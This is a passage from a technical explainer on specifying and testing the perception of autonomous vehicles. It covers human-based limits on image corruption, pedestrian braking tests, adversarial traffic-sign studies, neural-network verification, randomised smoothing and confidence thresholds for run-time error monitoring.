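The intervals account for sampling error, but not for a new airport or a different camera. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a check before deployment. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the intervals used in the safety proof. If that probability is low, the proof gives little assurance about the new environment. The check requires data from the new environment with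 known true positions. They tested it on a simulated car that must climb a hill, not on TaxiNet.

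## Recognising objects through blur, fog and poor light

TaxiNet made far more errors in the dark than in good light, and fog, frost and a dirty lens can also degrade the images from a camera on a road. A requirement to handle such natural perturbations needs a limit, because no detector can find a pedestrian in fog so thick that the whole image is grey. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed using human sight to set the limit. If people can still recognise an object after the image has changed, the classifier must recognise it too.

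They distinguished changes that people can't see from visible changes that don't stop people from recognising the object. An existing formula can estimate when people start to see a change, which deals with invisible changes such as the faint noise that misled YOLO v4, but for visible changes somebody has to find out when people start failing to recognise the object.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

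The setting of an image filter is a poor measure of its effect. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a car in a bright one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore measure the effect on the image itself. They use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original remains in the changed version. The visual change is

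Δv = 1 − VIF

and it counts as 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. The scale runs from 0, for no loss, to 1, for an image in which nothing useful is left. One of their examples is a blurred photograph of a car with a visual change of 0.985, in which the widely used network ResNet50 failed to recognise the car.

To decide which image changes matter for safety, the researchers went through a published checklist of hazards in computer vision and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries. They then found 31 image filters that imitate these hazards and can be varied continuously, and tested eight of them, including blur, frost, noise, brightness and contrast.

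### A fifth of a second to spot a car

About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and had to choose between "car" and "not car". For each of the eight changes, the team prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

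The team sorted the images by how much they had visually changed and looked for the point at which people's accuracy first dropped significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They did the same for the share of images on which people gave the same answer before and after the change. They also repeated the experiment for four changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. The table gives the limits for six of the eight changes.

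| Change | Still the right answer, ImageNet | Still the same answer, ImageNet | Still the right answer, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | Not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

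People could apparently tell cars from other things when, as measured by the formula, only 2% of the visual information was left. But this was an easy task with two possible answers, and the limit for spotting a child beside a parked van could be much lower. The limits also fell sharply for low-resolution images. Hu and colleagues say engineers can reuse a limit only for the same task and the same kind of image, so a carmaker would need a new experiment to set a limit for detecting pedestrians with its own camera.

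A limit based on statistical significance also depends on the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, a drop in accuracy has to be larger to count as significant, so the range the classifier must handle widens.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by some of the same researchers. This time, 7,718 people chose from 16 categories to identify images changed in 14 ways. Five kinds of blur affected people in much the same way, and so did four kinds of noise, which suggests that one human experiment could be enough for each group. The classifier still has to be tested on each kind separately, because many networks performed better on one type of noise than on another that affects people similarly. Neither experiment included fog, so the limit for fog has yet to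 be measured.

### Two requirements and 13 classifiers that did not pass

The 2022 paper turns the human limits into two requirements. The first is that the classifier keeps getting the right answer:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on the originals

where t_c is the limit from the "right answer" column. The second is that it keeps giving the same answer:

share of answers unchanged when Δv ≤ t_p ≥ share unchanged after the smallest changes

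where t_p is the limit from the "same answer" column. The second requirement needs no labels, so engineers can check it on images that nobody has annotated.

A small worked example in the paper shows that a classifier can meet the first requirement but fail the second. ResNet50 was right on one of three original images and on two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy was one third in both cases, so it met the first requirement. It failed the second because it changed its answer on one of the six altered images, whereas it had kept all its answers on the three least altered images.

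The example also shows a gap in the first requirement. Human sight determines how much change the classifier must tolerate, but the accuracy it must reach depends on its own accuracy on clear images. A network that is wrong two times out of three can therefore pass, so the requirement needs a separate limit on errors, like those in the earlier cases.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers. None could be shown with 95% confidence to meet the requirements, and some clearly failed. On low-resolution images with altered contrast, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3%, which means it made more than 13 times as many errors.

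For others, the result is much less clear. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.1%, a difference of 0.45 percentage points with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval had to be zero or less, but it was

0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45 points

To pass at this standard error, ResNet50 would have had to be a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clear ones. That was hardly possible, because it was already right on 99.5% of the clear ones. The test result therefore leaves open whether ResNet50 met the requirement. The Swedish mammography trial avoided this problem by allowing a margin. With a margin of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed.

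### An average score over fixed corruptions

Researchers more often measure robustness with ImageNet-C, a benchmark from 2019. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by blur, noise, weather effects and digital faults, each at five preset strengths. A classifier's score is an average over all of them. A requirement based on ImageNet-C is easy to write, and easy to test because anyone can download the images.

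However, ImageNet-C's five corruption strengths leave large gaps in the scale of visual change. Shen and colleagues divided that scale into narrow bands and counted how many contained at least 20 test images. ImageNet-C covered 56% of the scale for Gaussian blur, mostly in the middle, and 33% for motion blur. For Gaussian noise, it had almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. As a result, two networks with nearly equal scores on noisy ImageNet-C images differed when the test covered the full scale, and another pair swapped ranks.

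The benchmark has also become too easy for current models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that networks now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and compression faults, so a high score may only mean that a network has seen such images before. They made a new benchmark with six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One large network recognised 99.8% of undistorted photographs, but only 45% when a mosaic of small pictures replaced the image and 25% when stickers covered the image. After training on the same kinds of distortion, it reached 81% on the mosaics and 67% on the images with stickers.

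Whether a detector has already trained on fog matters less to a car buyer than to a researcher. Training on fog is a good way to make a detector cope with it, as long as the fog in the test resembles fog on the road. The danger is that a supplier trains the detector for the listed changes and the car then encounters one that isn't on the list.

### The probability of error in likely conditions

A requirement can also limit the probability of error over the changes a classifier is likely to encounter. This is called probabilistic robustness. Engineers weight the error rate at each level of blur by how common that level is, as in Pai's calculation for runway signs.

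Shen and colleagues use a version in which every degree of visual change counts equally. If a(v) is the accuracy at visual change v, the score is the area under the accuracy curve:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

Engineers can choose other weights, such as a larger one for heavy snow if the system will be used in the Arctic. Equal weights make networks easier to compare, but R is then not the accuracy to expect on any particular road.

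An invented example shows how much the choice of requirement matters. Two classifiers label images at five levels of blur, and people recognise the objects up to level 4. The table also gives the share of images at each level for two places.

| Blur level | Dry inland road | Misty harbour | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none or slight) | 90% | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| 2 | 8% | 20% | 95% | 85% |
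| 3 | 1.5% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 15% | 70% | 85% |
| 5 (extreme) | 0.1% | 5% | 50% | 60% |

The verdicts depend on the requirement.

| Requirement | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the five levels of at least 75% | Met (80%) | Met (80%) |
| No loss of accuracy up to level 4, where people still succeed | Broken (87.5% instead of 95%) | Met (85%) |
| At most 6% errors on the inland road | Met (5.2%) | Broken (15.0%) |
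| At most 6% errors at the harbour | Broken (11.5%) | Broken (16.3%) |

The two classifiers do equally well on the fixed test. B, which is mediocre but steady, does better when judged by the human range. A has the lower probability of error on the inland road, because heavy blur is rare there.

A's low error rate on the inland road would not help much on a misty morning, because A is wrong about 30% of heavily blurred images and mist lasts for hours, just as a dark taxiway stays dark for the whole taxi. A buyer could prevent this by limiting the error rate at every level of blur up to the one at which people fail, and could use the probabilities to choose where the system may operate. None of these requirements guarantees the right answer for every image in a range, which matters most when someone alters the image on purpose.

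### Braking for pedestrians after dark

In tests, finished cars still avoid pedestrians less reliably in the dark. The American motoring organisation AAA drove four 2024 and 2025 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road (*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation*, 2025). At night, they avoided a collision in 60% of tests, while the older models AAA tested in 2019 avoided none. In daylight, with the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear, the newer cars avoided a collision in 95% of tests.

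The average hides large differences between cars, as it does with the error rates of face matchers. Carscoops reports that one of the four, the 2025 Toyota Camry, avoided every collision at night. If each car made the same number of runs, the other three together avoided fewer than half. The test speed was also modest compared with the American standard, which requires braking for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. At 45 mph, a car needs more than three times the braking distance than in the test, so it has to detect the pedestrian from much further away.

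In preliminary US government tests, automatic emergency braking systems in 2025 vehicle models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The regulator gives this as a reason for its proposal to delay the braking standard until 2031.

Clothing that helps drivers see a pedestrian can make the pedestrian harder for a car to detect. In AAA's night tests, some cars responded better when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, while others failed to detect the dummy at all. IIHS, an American road safety institute, had already reported the same problem in January 2025 in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*.

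The German motoring club ADAC tested six current cars in the dark and published the results in October 2026. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six detected an adult in an ordinary safety vest in time. But the cars often failed to recognise people in highly reflective clothing in time, and children were at particular risk, according to WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026). ADAC's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), mentions reflective work clothes and children's clothes. SMIRK's second network also rejected a construction worker, although these cars may have failed for a different reason.

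None of these tests measures the miss rate of the camera's classifier, because the radar, the tracker or late braking can also cause a collision. Despite the systems' faults, IIHS found in earlier research that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%.

Whole cars can also be tested in fog. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, describes ADAC tests in a hall that can produce heavy rain and dense fog on demand. A regulator could therefore specify a fog density and require every car to brake in it.

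### Where human sight is the wrong standard

One objection to the human standard is that machines can sometimes outperform people. In Shen and colleagues' tests with Gaussian noise, the three best of 21 networks were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded about 0.85. Radar can also detect objects in fog that hides them from any driver. A requirement that applies only where people can see sets no minimum performance in worse conditions, even if the equipment could meet one.

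The 2020 proposal partly answers this, because Hu and colleagues offer human performance as the minimum for a classifier, and engineers can demand more. But a minimum can easily end up being treated as the full requirement, and engineers can't use a measure of change in camera images to set a limit for radar.

The objection is stronger where people also fail. More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark, according to Carscoops. If drivers can't see someone in dark clothes on an unlit road, the car doesn't have to detect that person either under a human-based requirement, although this is when the driver most needs help. For emergency braking, it is better to base the limit on the car's speed and stopping distance, as with Gauerhof and colleagues' limit of 50 metres.

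Hu and colleagues (2022) respond to the complaint that human performance may be too hard to match. They keep it as the standard so that the comparison is fair, and suggest that training on a wider range of altered images might help. The later study by Shen and colleagues partly supports this suggestion. After they retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 altered images, its accuracy under glass blur, which resembles the view through frosted glass, rose from 57% to 77% of the human level over the full scale. No network in that study matched people's accuracy over the full scale, and the gap was widest for blur.

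Li and colleagues got a more favourable result a year later, when the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people on most of the distortions tested. But Li and colleagues picked the best of 58 models separately for each distortion, whereas a car has to use the same detector in all weathers. Their distortions were also artificial, such as stickers and mosaics, so the result doesn't show that the gap for blur has closed.

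The standard of "human sight" also depends on viewing time. Li and colleagues let people look at each image for 2.5 seconds, while Hu and colleagues allowed 0.2 seconds. A driver approaching a crossing in mist sees a moving scene for several seconds and could probably recognise a pedestrian in worse conditions than someone given a single glance. The requirement should therefore specify how long people may look, or two laboratories could derive different limits for the same detector.

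The human standard is appropriate for reflective clothing, which makes the wearer easier for people to see but harder for some cars to detect. However, the formal requirements do not cover clothing, because they apply only to image changes that engineers can write as a formula. In 2020, Hu and colleagues named a pedestrian's change of clothes as one they could not yet express that way. Until someone can, testers have to dress the dummy in different clothes, as AAA and ADAC did.

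## Traffic signs altered on purpose

Someone who wants a car to misread a traffic sign can look for an adversarial perturbation, a change that, unlike fog or blur, is chosen to make the classifier fail. A human driver may hardly notice it. In 2018, researchers kept an object-detection network from detecting a stop sign by putting printed stickers on the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what it called the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system.

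### Thirty tests on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for a February 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, they list five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but don't say which four they tested.

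They recreated three published methods of hiding a sign, from 2018, 2019 and 2022. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs against two publicly available detectors and checked whether the effect carried over to the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. They tested each of these five pairings of car and sign with six alterations, making 30 combinations. For each combination, the car drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine.

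The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never fooled the car. The other two always did, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacks were not designed for. The 2022 method had a reported success rate of 89.8% and had once fooled a commercial car, but it failed in all of these tests.

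Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so any single combination is weak evidence, but the 84 failed runs together are stronger evidence. However, the low speed probably helped the cars by giving them more time to recognise the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

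### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues think memory is one reason for the low success rate. They placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

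A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise the sign only once. Suppose that an approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and that an alteration works in each stretch with probability x. If the stretches are independent, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, the car misses a real sign in 3% of approaches but displays a false one in 97%. Memory therefore reduces misses but increases false alarms.

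Wang and colleagues used this model to reassess the published attacks. Against the detector it was designed for, the 2022 method hid a stop sign in 89% of images taken from less than 5 metres away, but in only 3% of those taken from between 15 and 20 metres. It averaged 47.5% over the whole approach, but the estimate falls to 5.2% when memory is included, because the car would almost always register the sign at the middle distances. For the 2019 method, used against detectors it was not designed for, they estimate a success rate of 12% for hiding a real sign and 64% for making a false one appear, though they did not test false signs on the cars.

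Like the binomial formula for runway signs, the model assumes independence, but an alteration that works in one stretch may well work in the next. The car tests also fit the explanation poorly. The stickers fooled only one of the four cars, and it was one that remembers signs, not the one without a lasting memory. With so few cars, differences between their networks could matter more than memory.

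### No small change may alter the answer

A test of three attack methods can't rule out a fourth. Researchers therefore use a requirement that covers every possible change up to a given size. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, apply it to networks that classify traffic signs. If F(x) is the network's answer for image x, the network is locally robust at x when

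F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size permitted.

This local version concerns a single image. The global version applies the same requirement to every image in a set, such as all the test images. That set cannot sensibly include all possible images, because a long series of changes, each no larger than ε, can turn any picture of a stop sign into any picture of a speed limit sign. If no change in the series may alter the answer, the classifier has to give the same answer for every image.

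A classifier that answers "stop" to every image is perfectly robust, because no change to an image changes its answer, but it is useless. Researchers therefore measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly both in their original form and under every permitted change. With ten equally common categories, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 10%.

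The requirement also depends on how engineers measure the size of a change. The most common measure, L∞, is the largest change in any single colour value. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L0 is the number of changed pixels. The table compares three changes to a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
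| Every colour value shifts by 8 levels out of 255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One white pixel turns black | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| A black sticker covers 5 by 5 white pixels | 1 | 8.66 | 25 |

Researchers often set the limit for such images at an L∞ of 8/255, which is just large enough to allow the change in the first row. The sticker covers only about 2% of the image, but its largest change to a pixel value is more than 30 times this limit. A network could therefore meet the requirement on every test image and still fail to recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it.

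### Bounding every neuron

One way to prove local robustness is to calculate the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Consider a tiny network that receives two brightness values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network classifies an image as a stop sign if s is above 0. For the original image, h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.6, so the network classifies it as a stop sign.

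If each brightness value can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The lowest possible h₁ is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the highest possible h₂ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The output s is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that the answer stays the same for all the infinitely many images in this range.

With changes of up to 0.2, the same calculation fails. The lowest h₁ is 0.2 and the highest h₂ is 0.6, so the bound on s is −0.4. But no single image produces both of these values, since h₁ is lowest for a dark x₁ and h₂ is highest for a bright one. We can get a better bound by splitting the problem into two cases:

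- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then s = (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and s = 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2.

The output is positive in both cases, so the network is robust to changes of up to 0.2. It is not robust to changes of up to 0.3, because the counterexample x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.7 gives s = 0.

Verification tools work the same way on much larger networks. Every neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases. The tools keep the number manageable by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs, as in the step that reduced s to x₁, and by splitting a case only when its bound is too weak. They also process many cases at once on graphics processors.

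### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the network's neurons. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no change with an L2 size below R can alter the result, where

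R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p_A = 0.99 it gives 2.33, and for p_B = 0.01 it gives −2.33. With σ = 0.25, the radius R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The formula follows from how the noisy copies move when the original image changes. A change of size d shifts them all by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this reduces the probability of the leading answer from Φ(2.33), which is 99%, to Φ(2.33 − d/σ). When d reaches 0.58, the shift is 2.33 standard deviations and the probability may have dropped to 50%, so another answer could be equally likely.

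Doubling the noise to 0.5 would double the radius to 1.16 if p_A and p_B stayed the same. But if the extra noise reduced p_A to 0.85 and raised p_B to 0.15, the radius would be 0.52, smaller than the original radius.

Engineers have to estimate the true probabilities from a sample of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives a p_A of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and therefore a radius of 0.69 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius rises only to 1.00. Even 1,000 copies per image require a lot of computation for a car, because a camera that takes 10 images per second would require 10,000 runs of the network per second.

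The same radius also allows a smaller shift per colour value in a larger image, because L2 adds up the changes over all the values. An L2 radius of 0.58 allows a shift of 2.7 levels out of 255 in every colour value of a 32 by 32 pixel image, but only 0.4 of a level in a 224 by 224 pixel image, which has 150,528 values.

### Proved robustness and survived attacks

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best tools combine bounds on neurons with case splitting and run on graphics processors. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois.

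The competition still uses the three traffic sign networks that Postovan and Erașcu proposed. The networks distinguish 43 types of German road sign, and two of the networks are more than 95% accurate. For three images per network, the tools had to decide whether changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels in every colour value could change the network's answer. This gave 45 cases, each with a limit of eight minutes.

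No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 and left nine unresolved. The three largest limits on the size of change cover only 27 cases, nine each, so at least nine of the counterexamples must come from the limits of 1 or 3 levels, which are at most about 1% of the scale. These networks are unusually hard to analyse because nearly all their weights are restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory. That may explain the unresolved cases, but the counterexamples are real failures regardless of the network's design.

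Networks trained for robustness do much better. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by how often they still classify images correctly when a standard set of attack programs searches for changes that cause errors. The table shows results for an L∞ limit of 8/255, which means that no pixel value can change by more than 8/255 of its full range.

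| Network | Right on unaltered images | Right under known attacks | Proved right under any permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top of RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% | Not reported |
| Trained for proofs, 2020 | 44.7% | 32.6% | 32.2% |
| Trained for proofs, 2026 competition | 57.2% | Not reported | 35.5% |

In the last two columns, accuracy under known attacks is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may still succeed, and proven accuracy is a lower limit. For the competition network in the last row, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1.3% of the images, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. For the network at the top of RobustBench, it could be anywhere up to 73.7%.

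A better attack can later lower this upper limit. One network on RobustBench classified 75.3% of images correctly under the standard attacks, but only 73.1% under an attack adapted to its design. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. If a contract had required 75% under all known attacks, the first network's supplier would have been in breach once the adapted attack was published, even though the supplier had changed nothing.

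Smaller changes are easier to handle. With a limit of 2/255 instead of 8/255, Ladner and colleagues report a network with 83.5% accuracy and 66.0% proved accuracy. The competition also includes a small object detector, which must still report the object in at least one box after the change. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The requirement limits misses but not false alarms.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the main part of the competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its two developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce proofs of robustness, which a separate program could then check.

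### The price in accuracy

Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points, for the mildest attacks on CIFAR-10, to 17.5 points on a similar collection with 100 categories. About half of the networks were compared with a related design because nobody had published a figure for an ordinary network of the same design. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

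When nobody is attacking, the top robust network makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison, which is right on 99.5% of the images. The leaderboard seems to show a loss of only 1.1 percentage points between ordinary training and the top entry, but the top network is much larger than the ordinary one listed, and its developers trained it on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

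Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers alter a share q of all images, and that an altered image always fools the ordinary network. The two networks make equally many errors when

0.5% × (1 − q) + 100% × q = 6.3% × (1 − q) + 26.3% × q

which gives a q of about 7%. Very few road signs carry adversarial stickers, so by this count the ordinary network is the better choice.

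The number of errors is a poor measure of harm, however, because an attacker can choose the stop sign at the most dangerous junction, and the altered sign may then fool every passing car that uses the same network. A buyer worried about this could accept a higher error rate on ordinary images, but should set both a maximum for that rate and a minimum for robust accuracy.

Some designs reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images by combining an ordinary network with a robust one. One such entry on RobustBench classifies 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, and 69.7% under attack. It is 1.5 points more accurate than the top entry on unaltered images and 4 points less accurate under attack.

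### Proofs for stickers and camera movement

The requirement can cover any change inside one small area of the image, which describes a sticker much better than an L∞ or L2 bound does. One way to prove this kind of robustness is to classify narrow strips of the image separately and take a vote among the results.

Suppose an image of a sign is 64 pixels wide. The system cuts it into 64 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and the last three wrapping around to the left edge. A network classifies each strip separately, and the system chooses the most common answer. A sticker 10 pixels wide can overlap at most 13 strips (10 + 4 − 1), wherever it is and whatever is printed on it. Each of those strips can switch its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the sticker can reduce the lead by at most 26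 votes. If "stop" leads by 50 votes to 14, the lead is 36 and no sticker of that width can change the answer.

This defense also lowers accuracy, because a strip four pixels wide shows very little of a sign. The proof holds only for the stated number and width of stickers. Two stickers of this width could reduce the lead by 52 votes, which is more than enough to overturn the result. A poster over the whole sign touches every strip, so no vote of this kind can protect against it.

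Other proofs cover movements of the camera. The competition has 100 such cases, for networks that recognise 20 types of indoor object. Researchers used a dense three-dimensional scan of the scene to calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take while the camera moves or turns within a given range. The tools had to prove that no image within those bounds changes the network's answer. The best tools proved 93 cases and found counterexamples in six.

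These proofs deal with a change that really happens to a camera, but only for tiny movements. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. A car that travels at 30 mph and takes 10 images per second moves 1.3 metres between images. If each proof covers 0.01 millimetres in either direction, covering one metre would take 50,000 proofs for each object.

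## An image classifier's confidence scores checked against its errors

No classifier recognises every sign that is altered or seen through fog, but if a wrong answer has a low confidence score, the car can disregard it and slow down. Networks attach a score to every answer, but wrong answers often get high scores too. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) therefore warn engineers against using raw scores to detect errors. A buyer can require that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, that they match the actual error rate, or both.

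### Errors and correct answers that remain

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) explain how to measure the separation in a report that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory. Engineers choose a threshold t and accept only answers with a confidence score of at least t. They then calculate two rates:

remaining error rate = wrong answers accepted / all images

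remaining accuracy rate = right answers accepted / all images

For the other images, the system uses a safe fallback, such as slowing the car or, when IDx-DR returns "insufficient quality", referring the patient to a specialist. Accepted wrong answers are the dangerous ones, so the remaining error rate should be as low as possible. But a classifier whose scores are always low has a remaining error rate of zero and keeps the car permanently in fallback. A requirement therefore also needs a minimum remaining accuracy rate.

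The two rates come from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning with Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020), which compares five ways of obtaining a confidence score on three public image collections: handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 43 types of German traffic sign.

| Method | Source of the confidence score | Network runs per image |
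|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The network's largest output, after a formula has made all outputs positive and scaled them to add up to 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The average of many runs, each with some randomly chosen neurons switched off | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | The average of several separately trained networks | 7 |
| Learned confidence | An extra output trained together with the answer | 1 |
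| Evidential deep learning | The amount of evidence that the network assigns to each category | 1 |

Learned confidence works by giving the network part of the correct answer during training, at a price. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the correct category and c its confidence output. The training program replaces p with cp + (1 − c) and minimises the penalty

−ln(cp + 1 − c) − λ ln(c)

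where λ sets the price of low confidence. Take λ = 0.5. If p is only 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 at full confidence and 0.86 at c = 0.5, so training pushes the confidence down. If p is 0.95, the penalty is 0.05 at full confidence and 0.37 at c = 0.5, so training pushes it up.

On CIFAR-10, a threshold could reduce the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2%, but it would also reduce the remaining accuracy rate from about 88% to 75%. Out of every 100 images, the threshold would reject about 10 wrong answers and 13 right ones, so the system would have to use its fallback for 23. Of the 77 answers it accepted, 2 would be wrong, or 2.6%.

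The results for traffic signs were much better. Bloomfield and colleagues note that with some methods, more than 80% of answers were both correct and accepted, and the remaining error rate was below 0.1%. At 80%, a car would have no usable answer for almost one sign in five. Bloomfield and colleagues still consider these results well short of what a safe and effective system needs.

Henne and colleagues got the best results overall from deep ensembles, followed by learned confidence. The comparison wasn't quite even, because learned confidence ran on a larger network than the other methods. Plain softmax scores did better than the researchers had expected, particularly on traffic signs, but those scores came from a small six-layer network. When they tried softmax with the larger network on CIFAR-10, the scores were badly overconfident and much less useful for removing errors.

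Both rates count wrong answers, not unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging run-time checks by the classifier's errors, because a classifier can mislabel a familiar image and correctly label an unfamiliar one. For example, SMIRK's second network rejected the construction worker as unfamiliar, although the detector had usually found him.

### Resetting the threshold after each training

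Bloomfield and colleagues reject a contract term such as "accept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9", because the same number means different things for different networks. Deep ensembles and learned confidence removed errors about equally well, but learned confidence usually gave lower scores. A threshold of 0.7 for learned confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as 0.9 did for the ensembles. The scores from learned confidence also depend on the setting λ, so a developer can shift them all by changing it.

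They conclude that a requirement should specify the two rates, and that engineers must find a suitable threshold each time they train or retrain the network. Suppose a contract allows a remaining error rate of at most 0.1% and requires a remaining accuracy rate of at least 80%. An invented test on 10,000 signs illustrates the effect of retraining.

| | Threshold | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Contract |
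|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.90 | 8,500 | 8 | Met |
| Retrained network | 0.90 | 9,300 | 120 | Broken |
| Retrained network, new threshold | 0.97 | 8,700 | 8 | Met |

The retrained network is better because it keeps more correct answers at the same remaining error rate. With the old threshold, however, it would let through 15 times as many dangerous errors.

Engineers should choose the threshold on one set of images and measure the rates on another. If they pick the threshold that gives the best result on the test images, the measured error rate will be too low. The test also has to be large. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 3,000 independent signs with no accepted errors.

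### Calibration error from three bins

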